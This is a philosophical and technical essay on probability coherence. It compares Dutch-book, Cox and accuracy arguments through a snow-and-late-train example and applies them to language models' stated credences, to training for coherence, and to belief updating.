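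| Stated number | Snow | Late train given snow | Snow and a late train | Product of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| p² | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2p/(1 + p) | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.462 | 0.50 |

The squared credences satisfy the product rule and those in the last row violate it, although both systems have the same status under Cox's theorem. A bettor could exploit both. The system in the last row loses about four cents on bets priced at its three numbers. It loses far more on snow alone, because it will pay 67 cents each for a bet on snow and a bet against it, and only one can win.

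The system from the running example, with 0.5 for snow, 0.6 for a late train given snow and 0.4 for both, may be another case of this. Its numbers could stand for probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3, which satisfy the product rule. Raising the stated odds to the power 1.71 is one rescaling that gives these values. Odds of 3 to 2 become 2 to 1, odds of 2 to 3 become 1 to 2, and even odds stay even. On this reading, the system states numbers closer to one half than its opinions warrant.

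The stated credences in any proposition and its denial still add up to 1, because the rescaling treats odds for and odds against in the same way, so checking that sum would not reveal the fault. The fault appears when a proposition is split into two parts. Snow with a punctual train has probability 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which the system would state as about 0.28. It would then give 0.40 and 0.28 to the two kinds of snowy day, a total of 0.68, but only 0.50 to snow.

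### What fixes the scale

The chapter *Probabilism* compares degrees of belief with mass. Calling the mass of a piece of iron 2 is partly a convention, since a scale of squared kilograms would rank objects in the same order. Kilograms are more convenient because masses on that scale add, so two one-kilogram blocks balance a two-kilogram block.

The package principle allows something similar for credences, because it lets people combine bets and compare their total value with a sure dollar. For Ramsey, having a definite degree of belief also included being willing to bet at the same odds whatever the stake. A credence of 0.36 must then mean that a bet is worth 36 percent of its stake, so credences cannot be rescaled. Scoring rules, which penalise a stated probability once the outcome is known, can fix the scale without trading.

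Cox's requirements don't include a payoff such as a guaranteed dollar, so they don't determine which numerical scale credences must use. Jaynes compares choosing probabilities as the scale to choosing the Kelvin scale in thermodynamics. A Fahrenheit thermometer can work properly, but using its readings in a formula written for kelvins gives wrong answers.

Norton says that the Dutch-book argument depends mostly on the assumption that beliefs lie on a scale of real numbers. The squared credences count against this, because they lie on such a scale and even obey the product rule, yet they lead to a sure loss only if someone also treats them as prices.

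### Two meanings of a conditional credence

In the betting argument, P(A|B) is the price of a bet on A that is called off if B is false, and the argument doesn't require anyone to reason from the supposition that B is true.

For Cox, P(A|B) starts as the plausibility of A in a state of information that includes B. Van Horn proves that the requirements are consistent by taking a state of information to be a probability distribution and adding B to it by conditioning on B. The requirements don't define adding B as conditioning, but the theorem shows that, on some scale, it must amount to conditioning.

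Credence on a supposition can differ from the value of a called-off bet, which is refunded if the condition fails. In the example of CIA surveillance, the credence is low but the bet is worth a lot. The low number goes in Cox's product rule and the high one in the bettor's. A question to a language model that begins "if it snows" mentions neither a price nor a refund, so the answer is closer to Cox's notion, credence on a supposition.

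### One violation or a pattern

Under the betting argument, a single violation of the product rule shows a fault, because the three numbers involved already allow a sure loss. Under Cox's theorem, a single violation may not show a fault, because rescaling the numbers can make the rule hold. Such a rescaling always exists for a single set of three numbers if none of them is 0 or 1 and the number for "A and B" is lower than both the number for B and the number for A given B.

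Cox's requirements can allow even credences that guarantee a large betting loss. Suppose a system gives 0.9 to snow, 0.9 to a late train given snow, and 0.01 to both. A bettor could win 80 cents from it in every outcome. But an increasing function can turn 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.01 into 0.36, and the new numbers satisfy the product rule because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Cox's requirements don't exclude this rescaling, though it is hard to believe that a system that states 0.01 could mean 0.36.

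Rescaling can't repair other violations, and a few of these involve only two numbers. For example, a system might give 0.50 to snow and 0.55 to snow with a late train. Rescaling keeps the order, and a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. Most violations become irreparable only in combination with other credences. Suppose the system in the running example, with its 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, also gives 0.5 to rain, 0.6 to a late bus given rain, and 0.3 to both. A rescaling can repair the first set of numbers on its own, and the second set is already coherent. But together they require F to return both 0.4 and 0.3 for the same two inputs, which no function can do.

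The same thing can happen with denials. Credences of 0.7 in "late" and 0.4 in "not late" add up to 1.1, which rescaling can correct. But if the system also gives 0.6 to rain and 0.35 to no rain, no rescaling can turn its credences into probabilities. It finds a late train more credible than rain and a punctual train more credible than no rain, and probabilities would have to reverse one of these comparisons.

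A researcher could test the product rule on every scale at once. Cox's proof gives each plausibility a distance from certainty, and these distances add when "and" joins propositions. In the running example, the distance for 0.4 must equal the distances for 0.5 and 0.6 added together. Each further set of answers adds another equation, and higher stated numbers must have shorter distances. A linear program, the kind of calculation that finds a bettor's largest guaranteed profit, can check whether any distances meet all these conditions. The test would need a tolerance for noise, since a model that answers 0.40 once and 0.38 the next time would otherwise fail.

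### Numbers that go straight into a calculation

Squared credences can lose money even for people who never bet, because many users multiply a stated probability by a cost without asking what scale it is on. Suppose that arriving late would cost a commuter $50 and that a taxi costs $25 more than the train. The system with squared credences has an underlying probability of 0.6 that the train will be late, so the expected cost of being late is $30 and the commuter should take the taxi. But the system states 0.36, and a program that uses this number calculates an expected cost of $18 and chooses the train. Given the underlying probability, this choice costs the commuter $5 more on average than taking the taxi.

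The running system's decisions can also depend on which calculation a program happens to use. Suppose an insurance policy pays $100 if it snows and the morning train is late. A program that uses the stated credence of 0.4 that both will happen values the policy at $40, while one that multiplies 0.5 by 0.6 values it at $30. At a price of $35, only the first program would buy it. If the stated credences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 really stand for probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3, the policy is worth about $33, so both valuations are wrong.

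The betting argument's stricter standard is the right one for numbers used in this way, because an expected-value calculation, like the betting argument, multiplies each credence by an amount of money and adds the results. Norton rejects the Dutch-book argument as a general proof, but he accepts that money is the measure of belief in some circumstances, such as casinos, insurance and futures markets. A program that compares expected costs is in much the same position. Even so, a sure loss isn't always the most serious problem. As Hájek remarks, it is better to lose a penny for certain than to face a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars, and a coherent system could choose the second if its credences were bad enough.

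Cox's more lenient standard still helps a designer decide how to repair a system. If one rescaling corrects all of the system's violations, the designer can convert the numbers before they enter the calculation and leave the system's opinions alone. For the squared credences, the designer would take square roots. If no rescaling works, some of the opinions have to change.

The product rule alone can't identify the right conversion, since the squared credences already obey it, but lotteries can help. If ten tickets are equally likely to win, the probability that the winner is among a given three is 0.3, so a system that gives 0.09 is squaring its probabilities. Suppose the system in the running example gives credences of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 that the winner is among a given four, five and six of the ten tickets. Those numbers then equal the probabilities they stand for, so its 0.6 for a late train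 given snow can't mean 2/3. Its three numbers about snow and the train therefore violate the product rule on every scale, unless it uses one scale for lotteries and another for trains. Using two scales would also violate Cox's requirements, which call for a single scale throughout.

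## The argument from accuracy and what a training loss rewards

De Finetti also argued for the rules of probability using the penalties of a scoring rule instead of bets. In *Theory of Probability* (1974), he showed that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones with a lower penalty in every possible outcome. The philosopher James Joyce turned this into a case for probabilism in 1998. He held that credences should be as close to the truth as possible, so it is irrational to keep credences when others are certain to be closer. Of the three arguments, this is the closest to how AI systems learn, because training adjusts a network to lower a penalty of this kind.

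### Why incoherent credences score worse

De Finetti used the Brier score, which squares the distance between a credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one). *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an example that shows why the squaring matters. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if they state 0.6, and 0.2425 if they state 0.65. If the penalty were the plain distance, they would expect 0.48 from stating 0.6 and 0.47 from stating 0.65, so they would do better by exaggerating. A scoring rule is proper if people always expect the lowest penalty from stating their actual credence. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, whose penalty for a credence of x is −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false.

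Predd and colleagues prove de Finetti's result for every continuous proper score, with the penalties summed over a finite list of propositions. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every outcome. If a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every outcome.

The proof for the Brier score uses the same picture as the proof about bets. Suppose the credences are 0.7 that a train is late and 0.4 that it is on time. The nearest coherent credences are 0.65 and 0.35. If the train is late, the incoherent pair has a penalty of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and the coherent pair 0.245. If it is on time, the penalties are 0.85 and 0.845. The coherent pair has the lower penalty in both cases because the shortest path from the incoherent pair meets the line of coherent credences at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the coherent pair is then closer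 than the incoherent pair to both ends of the line, which represent the two outcomes. For other proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace the squared distance with a more general measure that has a similar property.

The other half of the theorem, that no alternative does better than a coherent set of credences in every outcome, follows from properness. A coherent set has a lower average penalty than any alternative when the average is weighted by the set's own probabilities. An alternative that did better in every outcome would have a lower average than the coherent set, so no such alternative exists.

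Later papers have weakened the assumptions about the score. Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, drops the requirement that penalties add across propositions. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that no weaker condition is enough.

### The running example under the logarithmic score

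These theorems concern plain propositions, which are either true or false. If it doesn't snow, there is no truth value against which to score a credence that the train will be late given snow. The usual solution is to score the conditional credence only if it snows, just as a conditional bet is called off if its condition isn't met. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, de Finetti's betting and scoring arguments lead to the same notion of coherence.

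The product rule comes from the convention of scoring a conditional credence only when its condition is true. Suppose snow has probability b, and snow with a late train has probability c. A credence of r that the train is late given snow then receives the penalty for a truth with probability c, the penalty for a falsehood with probability b − c, and no penalty otherwise. For any proper score, the average penalty is lowest when r = c/b, as the product rule requires. A different convention would give a different rule. If the score treated "if it snows, the train is late" as true on every day without snow, the best credence for b = 0.5 and c = 0.4 would be 0.9 instead of 0.8.

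In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) show how to find coherent credences that score better than an incoherent set of three. They choose new credences for snow and for a late train given snow so that the score improves by the same amount in all three outcomes, then multiply the two to get the credence for both. For the running example, this gives 0.535 for snow, 0.652 for a late train given snow and 0.348 for both.

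| Outcome | Penalty for 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | Penalty for 0.535, 0.652, 0.348 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, late train | 2.120 | 2.109 | 0.011 |
| Snow, punctual train | 2.120 | 2.109 | 0.011 |
| No snow | 1.204 | 1.193 | 0.011 |

The penalties are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. They are lower when it doesn't snow because the conditional credence isn't scored in that case.

The argument shows that at least one coherent set of credences is certain to score better than the system's original set, but other coherent sets can score worse. For example, the system could keep its credences of 0.5 and 0.6 but lower its credence that both events will happen to 0.3. If it then snowed and the train was late, its penalty would be 2.408 instead of 2.120.

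Paleka and colleagues also derive a formula for the improvement. It depends on only two numbers, the stated 0.4 and the product 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3:

−2 ln(√(0.3 × 0.4) + √(0.7 × 0.6)) = 0.011

The same formula applies to a system that gives one proposition a credence of 0.3 under one description and 0.4 under another. For this score, violating the product rule is equivalent to having two different credences in "snow and a late train".

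The improvement, like the guaranteed profit from bets, can be tiny when the condition is rare. For the earlier system that gave snow a credence of 0.01, the improvement is 0.0016 nats, even though the conditional credence was 0.9 and should have been 0.3. A training penalty of this kind would therefore do little to correct credences conditional on rare events.

### The choice of penalty

The argument depends on the score being proper. Suppose exactly one of three tickets will win, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each credence and the truth (1 for the winning ticket, 0 for the others). Someone who gives each ticket 1/3 has a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever ticket wins. Someone who gives each ticket 0 is incoherent, but is certain to do better, with a penalty of 1.

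A defender therefore needs a reason to exclude plain distance. The usual reason is that a good score shouldn't lead people with probabilistic credences to expect other credences to be more accurate. Critics reply that this requirement selects the score because it favors probabilities. In his chapter *Scoring rules*, Norton argues that the premises of the accuracy argument already contain its conclusion, the same complaint he makes about Cox's requirements and fair bets. The complaint seems fair against anyone who offers the argument as a proof from neutral premises.

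Another objection is that accuracy isn't all that matters in a belief. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, reports the view that support from evidence and effects on behaviour may matter as much, and that pursuing them can mean giving up some accuracy. Molinari replies that accuracy matters most in at least some settings, such as weather forecasts and economic forecasts by computer.

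### Lindley's transformation

In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley made a similar argument without requiring the score to be proper. In this argument, credences are acceptable only if no others do at least as well in every outcome and better in some. As Molinari presents it, Lindley assumed that penalties add across propositions and change smoothly with the credence. He also assumed that only one number is an acceptable credence for a proposition certain to be true, and only one other number for a proposition certain to be false. Lindley proved that acceptable credences obey the sum and product rules after a transformation that depends on the score.

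Let f₁(x) be the rate at which the penalty changes with the credence x if the proposition is true, and f₀(x) the rate if it is false. The transformed credence is

f₀(x) / (f₀(x) − f₁(x))

For the Brier score, f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(x) = −2(1 − x), so the formula gives x. Every smooth proper score likewise leaves credences unchanged. If the penalty is the cube of the distance from the truth, the formula gives x²/(x² + (1 − x)²). This turns 0.6 into about 0.69, so someone whose probability is about 0.69 does best to state 0.6 under this penalty.

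Some penalties make the running example acceptable. If the penalty is the distance raised to the power 2.71, the transformation is the earlier rescaling of the odds that turned the three credences into 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3. Someone with those probabilities would expect the lowest penalty from stating 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so no other numbers can score better in every outcome. Under the logarithmic score, however, some other credences would score better in every outcome.

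Lindley's theorem, like Cox's, yields probabilities only after a change of scale, but Lindley's score determines the scale, whereas Cox's requirements leave it open. Lindley's theorem also doesn't need the density requirement. It assumes that someone could state any number in a continuous range, which is much weaker than assuming that there are propositions with all those plausibilities. The theorem therefore applies to Halpern's twelve-point example. No rescaling can turn the plausibilities in that example into probabilities, so they are unacceptable under any score whose transformation keeps the order.

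Molinari describes two readings of the result and credits them to the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. If only the order of credences matters, acceptable credences are always probabilities in another notation. If the numbers themselves matter, the theorem shows how much one must assume about the score to get the ordinary rules of probability. Ajalloeian prefers Lindley's conclusion to ordinary probabilism because it gives people more freedom in how they represent uncertainty and doesn't beg the question by requiring a proper score.

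Lindley (1987) drew a stronger conclusion in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, claiming that probability could do anything that fuzzy logic or belief functions could do, and do it better. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers replied in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems* that some measures used in fuzzy logic also pass the scoring test. This counts against using the theorem to rule out everything that isn't called probability, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because such measures may be transformed probabilities.

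The developers of a trained system have already chosen its penalty, so that choice isn't a philosophical question. If they chose a proper score, the transformation changes nothing. Which propositions the penalty applies to is still an open question.

### What log loss rewards

Developers train language models mainly on log loss. For each token in a text, the penalty is −ln of the probability that the network gave to that token. Unlike the logarithmic score in the table, log loss adds no separate penalty for the probabilities of tokens that didn't occur. Log loss alone therefore wouldn't enforce coherence, because a system could give probability 1 to both "late" and "punctual" and incur no penalty when either word occurred. Networks can't do this because their final step, the softmax function, scales the probabilities of all possible next tokens so that they add up to 1. The sum rule for next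 tokens is therefore built into the network, and log loss rewards accuracy within that limit.

The training loss rewards accuracy in predicting text. If an author writes that a train has a 0.6 chance of being late, log loss rewards the model for predicting "0.6", whether or not the train was late. A model could predict text perfectly and still state incoherent credences about trains.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a theorem about cases like the following. Suppose that commuters wrote half of the training text about the night train and always say that it is usually late, while railway officials wrote the other half and always say that it isn't. Commuters write casually 80 percent of the time and formally 20 percent, and officials do the reverse. To reach the lowest possible log loss, the model must predict the right mixture of authors after each style. Such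 a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 when asked casually whether the night train is usually late, and 0.2 when asked formally.

A trader can ask the model a formal question and buy a $1 bet on the claim for 20 cents, then ask a casual one and sell the bet back for 80 cents. The trader gains 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. In general, if one group uses the two styles with probabilities (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and the other group uses them with the reverse probabilities, the sure gain is ρ. More data or a larger network can't remove this gain, because the model is already predicting the text as well as possible.

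Within one style the model's answers are coherent, because an average of coherent credences in plain propositions is always coherent. After a casual question, for example, the model gives the claim 0.8 and its denial 0.2. Dragonevskiy notes that averages need not be coherent once they include conditional credences, because they can then violate the product rule. Suppose one author gives 0.9 to snow, 0.9 to a late train given snow, and so 0.81 to snow and a late train together. Another gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. A model that predicts the answers of an author chosen at random, one question at a time, will average them to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.41. Each author is coherent, but the product rule requires the model's third answer to be 0.25.

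A single reasoner who thought each author equally likely to be right would answer the conditional question with 0.82, because snow would be evidence for the author who expected it. The average answer is 0.5 because supposing snow doesn't change which author is likely to be answering. A perfect predictor of text could therefore violate the product rule even when every question comes in the same style.

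### Is the model making a mistake?

One can reply to Dragonevskiy's theorem that the model is conditioning correctly, because style in the training text is evidence about who is writing, and so about what they will say. Dragonevskiy accepts this and agrees that the model makes no Bayesian error. The problem arises when people use the model, because someone who asks about the night train chooses the style freely, and that choice carries no information about the train. Log loss gives the model no way to learn which differences in wording should leave the answer unchanged.

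Both points are right, and they concern different propositions. The 0.8 and 0.2 are good credences about what an author will write in each style, and are incoherent only as credences about the train. Dragonevskiy therefore describes the defect as a mismatch between what training rewards and what users need.

Deciding which prompts should get the same answer takes judgment. Andrews would count disagreement between paraphrases as a violation, but would test coherence only within a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that different roles should give the same probabilities. Rewording a formal question casually produces a paraphrase, but addressing it to "a commuter" instead of "a railway official" changes the role.

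Dragonevskiy also measured incoherence in four small open models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) as the largest guaranteed profit per unit of stake. Within a single question format, the median was below 0.03 for every model, short of the 0.05 threshold Dragonevskiy had set in advance for continuing the project. A later analysis of the same data showed larger gaps between a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median was above 0.4 for comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths. This fits the theorem, though Dragonevskiy points out that matching a theorem to a pattern already found does not test the theorem.

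### Training for coherence

Andrews proposes that developers reward coherence directly by using the largest guaranteed profit as a training penalty. Calculating it doesn't require knowing what happened, so developers could generate any number of questions about snow and trains and penalise inconsistent answers. A second model could search for questions that expose violations. Andrews reports no training run, and intends the penalty only to supplement other training, because coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

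Rewarding accurate forecasts of real events may also help. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on forecasting outcomes, and that its forecasts became more consistent even though the training didn't target consistency. We would expect this from the accuracy argument if the reward is a proper score, because the argument then applies to the stated probabilities themselves.

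Dragonevskiy has trained models against a trader. The early experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter model and added the trader's profit from the best possible bets to the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The bets exploited two kinds of incoherence: credences in a claim and its denial that didn't add up to 1, and different credences in the same claim under different formats.

The first version removed most of the incoherence, but two of the four runs ended with accuracy no better than chance on simple chains of comparisons. Some credences had collapsed to 0.5 for everything, while others had become extreme and mutually consistent but no longer matched what was true. Both outcomes avoid a sure loss, and even a model that gives credence 1 to a falsehood and 0 to its denial is coherent.

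Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known. Comparing versions with and without the trader shows what each part contributed.

| Guaranteed profit per unit of stake | Before training | Ordinary penalty only | With Brier penalty | With Brier penalty and trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and denial (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Same claim in two formats (average) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

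The Brier penalty helped with denials but didn't reduce disagreement between formats, which fell only when the trader was present. Adding the trader didn't reduce factual accuracy, which was 85 percent with both additions and 83 percent with the Brier penalty alone. In another experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced the exact calculation with a small network that had to find profitable bets among worthless decoys. The network learned to put about 75 percent of its stakes on the profitable bets, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as the one trained with the exact calculation.

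The method was less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs collapsed. A small follow-up with different penalty weights avoided the collapse. Dragonevskiy also found that this model had been nearly certain of almost every answer before the training. Part of its apparent coherence was therefore overconfidence, and measuring the guaranteed profit doesn't show whether certainty is well founded.

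None of the trader's bets were called-off bets, so the experiments didn't train or test the product rule for conditional credences. They show that training can make a small model's credences follow two simple rules, as long as something else keeps those credences close to the truth.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a more radical change to what training rewards. Their design, Scientist AI, from the research organisation LawZero, first rewrites the training text so that "the night train is usually late" becomes a record that a particular commuter said so on a particular date. Whether the train is usually late is a separate, unobserved proposition, and the system must estimate its probability as part of explaining why people said what they did. A user could then ask about the train itself rather than what somebody would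 write about it. This addresses the cause of the problem in Dragonevskiy's theorem, because the system can use style as evidence about the speaker without treating it as a property of the train.

The training objective must be zero when every answer equals the probability obtained by conditioning a prior distribution on the records, and positive otherwise. A system that reached zero would obey the product rule for every condition with positive probability, because all its answers would come from one distribution. This coherence comes from the choice of target, and the target could still be wrong about the train if the prior or the records were bad.

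So far, Scientist AI is a specification. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for rewriting the text but do not give a finished algorithm, and they assume that training converges to the target. They expect that a real network will never represent a perfectly consistent distribution over so many propositions.

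## Whether a rule for suppositions also governs learning

Suppose a system tonight assigns credence 0.5 to snow, 0.6 to a late train given snow, and 0.3 to both snow and a late train. Tomorrow it finds snow on the ground. If it has learned nothing else, conditionalization requires its new credence in a late train to be 0.6, while the product rule allows any number. People easily confuse the two principles because both contain P(A|B), but an argument for one need not support the other.

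Suppose the system learns tomorrow that it has snowed, and then gives a late train 0.5 and a punctual one 0.5. Tonight's credences and tomorrow's are each coherent, so no set of bets at either day's prices alone guarantees a loss. The ordinary Dutch book uses prices from a single moment, so it can't show anything wrong with the change from 0.6 to 0.5. Ian Hacking made this point in 1967, and *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* (Howson 1993) credits him as the first to make it.

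### A loss spread over two days

David Lewis found a way to combine the prices of both days. Paul Teller published the argument in 1973 and credited it to Lewis, whose own version came out in 1999. The bettor must now also know the system's plan for updating. Suppose the bettor knows tonight that the system will assign a credence of 0.5 to a late train if it learns that snow has fallen. Howson's simplified version of the bets then works as follows.

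| The system's trade | Snow, late train | Snow, punctual train | No snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight: buys a called-off bet on a late train given snow, stake 1, for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Tonight: buys a bet on snow, stake 0.1, for 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Tomorrow, if it has snowed: sells a bet on a late train, stake 1, for 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | no bet |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

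If it snows, the system has bought a bet for 60 cents and sold it back for 50. The small bet on snow spreads that ten-cent loss over all three outcomes. In general, the loss is P(B) multiplied by the difference between P(A|B) and the planned credence, here 0.5 × 0.1. If the planned credence is higher than P(A|B), the bettor reverses every trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of this reversed case, in which a credence of 0.2 in the evidence, a conditional credence of 0.5 and a planned credence of 0.6 cost the believer two cents.

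Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987. If someone's credences obey the rules of probability and they plan to conditionalize, no bettor who learns only what that person learns can guarantee a profit from them in this way.

### Plans, predictions and changes of mind

As Lewis acknowledged, the bettor has no safe strategy without knowing the believer's plan, because the plan determines whether to buy or sell tonight. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a person who has no plan and simply reacts to the snow when it comes. Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, thinks that the bettor's knowledge matters less than it seems. By the believer's own credences, the plan creates a risk of loss with no chance of a compensating gain, and that is a defect even if no bettor exists. This answers the worry about bettors well, but the argument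 still doesn't apply to anyone without a plan.

Howson's main objection is a case where departing from conditionalization seems reasonable. Suppose you are certain of some proposition A, but you have grounds to fear a brain lesion that will make you doubt it tomorrow. Let B be the proposition that your credence in A tomorrow will be 0.7, and suppose your credence in B is 0.1. Since you are certain of A, your credence in A given B is 1. But if B is true, your credence in A tomorrow will by definition be 0.7. A bettor who knows this can take 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 cents from you for certain, although nothing seems wrong with your present opinions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen concluded that those opinions are incoherent. Howson replies that this assumes what is in dispute, that every such loss reveals an inconsistency.

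Howson accepts the diagnosis of David Christensen, who compared credences with ordinary beliefs. Someone who believes today that the train will be late, and tomorrow that it won't, has changed their mind without ever holding inconsistent beliefs. Similarly, the table combines two prices that the system accepts tonight with a third that it will accept only tomorrow. Restricting the argument to people whose planned credence is the price they now put on the called-off bet would assume the conclusion, because that price is their conditional credence by definition. Howson concludes that the Lewis–Teller argument is either trivial or unsound.

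Howson and Christensen seem to be right that a change of credence isn't an inconsistency. But the person with the lesion predicts a credence of 0.7 and would prevent it if they could, whereas the system in the table plans to hold 0.5. Tonight it both values a bet on a late train at 60 cents in the event of snow and intends to sell that bet for 50. Unless it expects to learn something besides the fact that it snowed, it intends to act on a credence that it now thinks is wrong. The argument works best as a criticism of such plans.

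### Exact, mistaken and overlapping evidence

Lewis's theorem assumes that the believer gave the evidence a credence above zero, but an exact temperature reading usually has a credence of zero. Rescorla's theorem covers such evidence by using Kolmogorov's treatment of conditional probability, which applies to all possible readings together. Suppose the system gives 0.5 to a temperature below freezing, and 0.3 to a temperature below freezing with a late train. Its planned credences in a late train must then average 0.6 over the readings below freezing. The same kind of condition applies to every other set of readings.

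Rescorla proves that a plan exposes the believer to a sure loss if and only if it breaks these conditions. The proof assumes that the sum rule extends to infinitely many propositions. A plan to hold 0.5 at every reading below freezing breaks the conditions, but a plan to hold 0.5 at exactly −3 degrees and 0.6 at all other readings below freezing can meet them, because a single reading makes no difference to an average over infinitely many. The theorem therefore constrains the plan as a whole but not the response to any one exact reading.

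A second assumption is that the evidence is true. A navigator can misjudge the distance to a landmark and become certain of something false. If the system in the table became certain of snow when none had fallen, and the train was on time, it would gain 45 cents overall instead of losing money. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2022) removes this assumption for evidence with positive credence, and *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2023) extends the result to evidence with a credence of zero. The bettor in these theorems shares the believer's mistaken certainties, because profiting from better information wouldn't show a flaw in the believer's plan.

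In the snow example, the bettor can offer tomorrow's bet as a called-off bet too. A system that is certain of snow will sell it for the same 50 cents. If no snow has fallen, both parties get their money back on the called-off bets, and the system still loses the five cents it paid for the bet on snow. If the system is instead wrongly certain that no snow has fallen, it will take on, without payment, any debt that is due only if snow has fallen, so the bettor can win then too.

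The last assumption is that the things one might learn exclude one another. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, points out that the theorems require this, and that without it people who don't conditionalize can also be immune to a sure loss. Overlapping evidence can even expose people who do conditionalize to a sure loss. Suppose snow, rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a friend who knows which is coming will truthfully name one kind of weather that isn't, but never snow. Conditionalizing on "it won't rain" raises the credence in snow from 1/3 to 1/2, and so does conditionalizing on "it won't be dry". A system that conditionalizes will therefore sell a bet that pays $1 if it snows for 33 cents before the friend speaks and buy it back for 50 cents afterward, losing 17 cents whatever the friend says.

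The system goes wrong because it considers only the content of the remark and ignores the fact that the friend made this remark rather than the other one. If snow is coming, the friend could have said either. Assuming the friend chooses at random in that case, the credence in snow given that the friend said "it won't rain" is still 1/3, and the sure loss disappears.

### What Cox's notation takes for granted

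In Cox's framework, (A|B,X) has the same value whether a reasoner adds B to X by supposing it or by discovering it, so conditionalization seems to follow from the theorem. If the reasoner's information is X tonight and "B, X" tomorrow, then tomorrow's plausibility for A, that the train is late, is (A|B,X), which the product rule relates to tonight's plausibilities.

But the theorem relates the plausibilities in two states of information, and it has no variable for time. Deriving a rule for learning from it takes two premises that are not among Cox's requirements. The first is that a reasoner who learns B moves to exactly the state "B, X", with nothing forgotten and nothing else learned. The second is that the reasoner assigns plausibilities to states of information in the same way before and after. The friend's remark violates the first premise, because the reasoner learned more than the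 remark's content, and the brain lesion violates the second.

Howson reports that Richard Jeffrey stated the second premise in terms of probabilities. If the new credence in B is 1, and learning B has not changed the credence in A given B, then the new credence in A must equal the old P(A|B), because once B is certain, the credence in A and the credence in A given B are the same number. Howson thinks an ideal reasoner would keep the credence in A given B unchanged whenever the evidence isn't about the reasoner's own beliefs. That credence would change only if the reasoner changed their mind about how snow bears on trains. Real reasoners do this, because new information often makes them notice consequences they had missed.

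Jeffrey also gave a rule for evidence that leaves some doubt about B:

p_new(A) = P(A|B) × p_new(B) + P(A|not B) × p_new(not B)

If an agent's credence in a late train is 0.6 given snow and 0.3 without it, and a forecast raises its credence in snow from 0.5 to 0.8, then under Jeffrey's rule its credence in a late train should rise from 0.45 to 0.54. The rule requires both conditional credences to stay fixed. Howson finds that requirement plausible but harder to defend, although Brad Armendt showed in 1980 that a version of the Lewis–Teller bets also penalises people who plan to break the rule.

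### Supposing, telling and training

Asking a model "If it snows, how likely is a late train?" involves no learning. The model holds this credence at the same time as its credences in snow and in snow with a late train, so the product rule, rather than conditionalization, is the relevant standard.

When a user writes "It is going to snow tomorrow" in the prompt, the model receives new information but its weights stay the same. The Lewis–Teller argument applies better here than it does to people, because a trader can find out the model's updating plan by running it with that sentence in the prompt, apart from the randomness of sampling. Christensen's point about changes of mind is also weaker here, because the same unchanged network produces the answers with and without the sentence, and someone could collect both within a minute.

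The premise that the model has become certain of snow is much more doubtful, since the writer may be unreliable. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the train will be late if it snows and 0.3 if it doesn't, and then answers 0.55 after reading the sentence. That answer fits Jeffrey's rule exactly if the sentence raised the model's credence in snow to 5/6, even though it looks like a violation of conditionalization. To tell whether it is a violation, a tester also has to ask the model how likely snow is after it reads the sentence.

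Training on reports of snow changes the network that produces the answers, so Jeffrey's condition becomes an empirical claim about the effects of training. It holds only if the model answers the "if it snows" question the same way afterward. The reports might describe stranded passengers or a railway that copes well with winter, and either could shift that answer. Even without such details, training adjusts the weights to make the reports more probable, and no step sets the new credence to the old P(A|B). A trader could learn the result in advance only by training a copy of the model. Neither Cox's theorem nor the one-time Dutch book gives a reason to expect the new credence to be 0.6.

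### Tests of updating within a prompt

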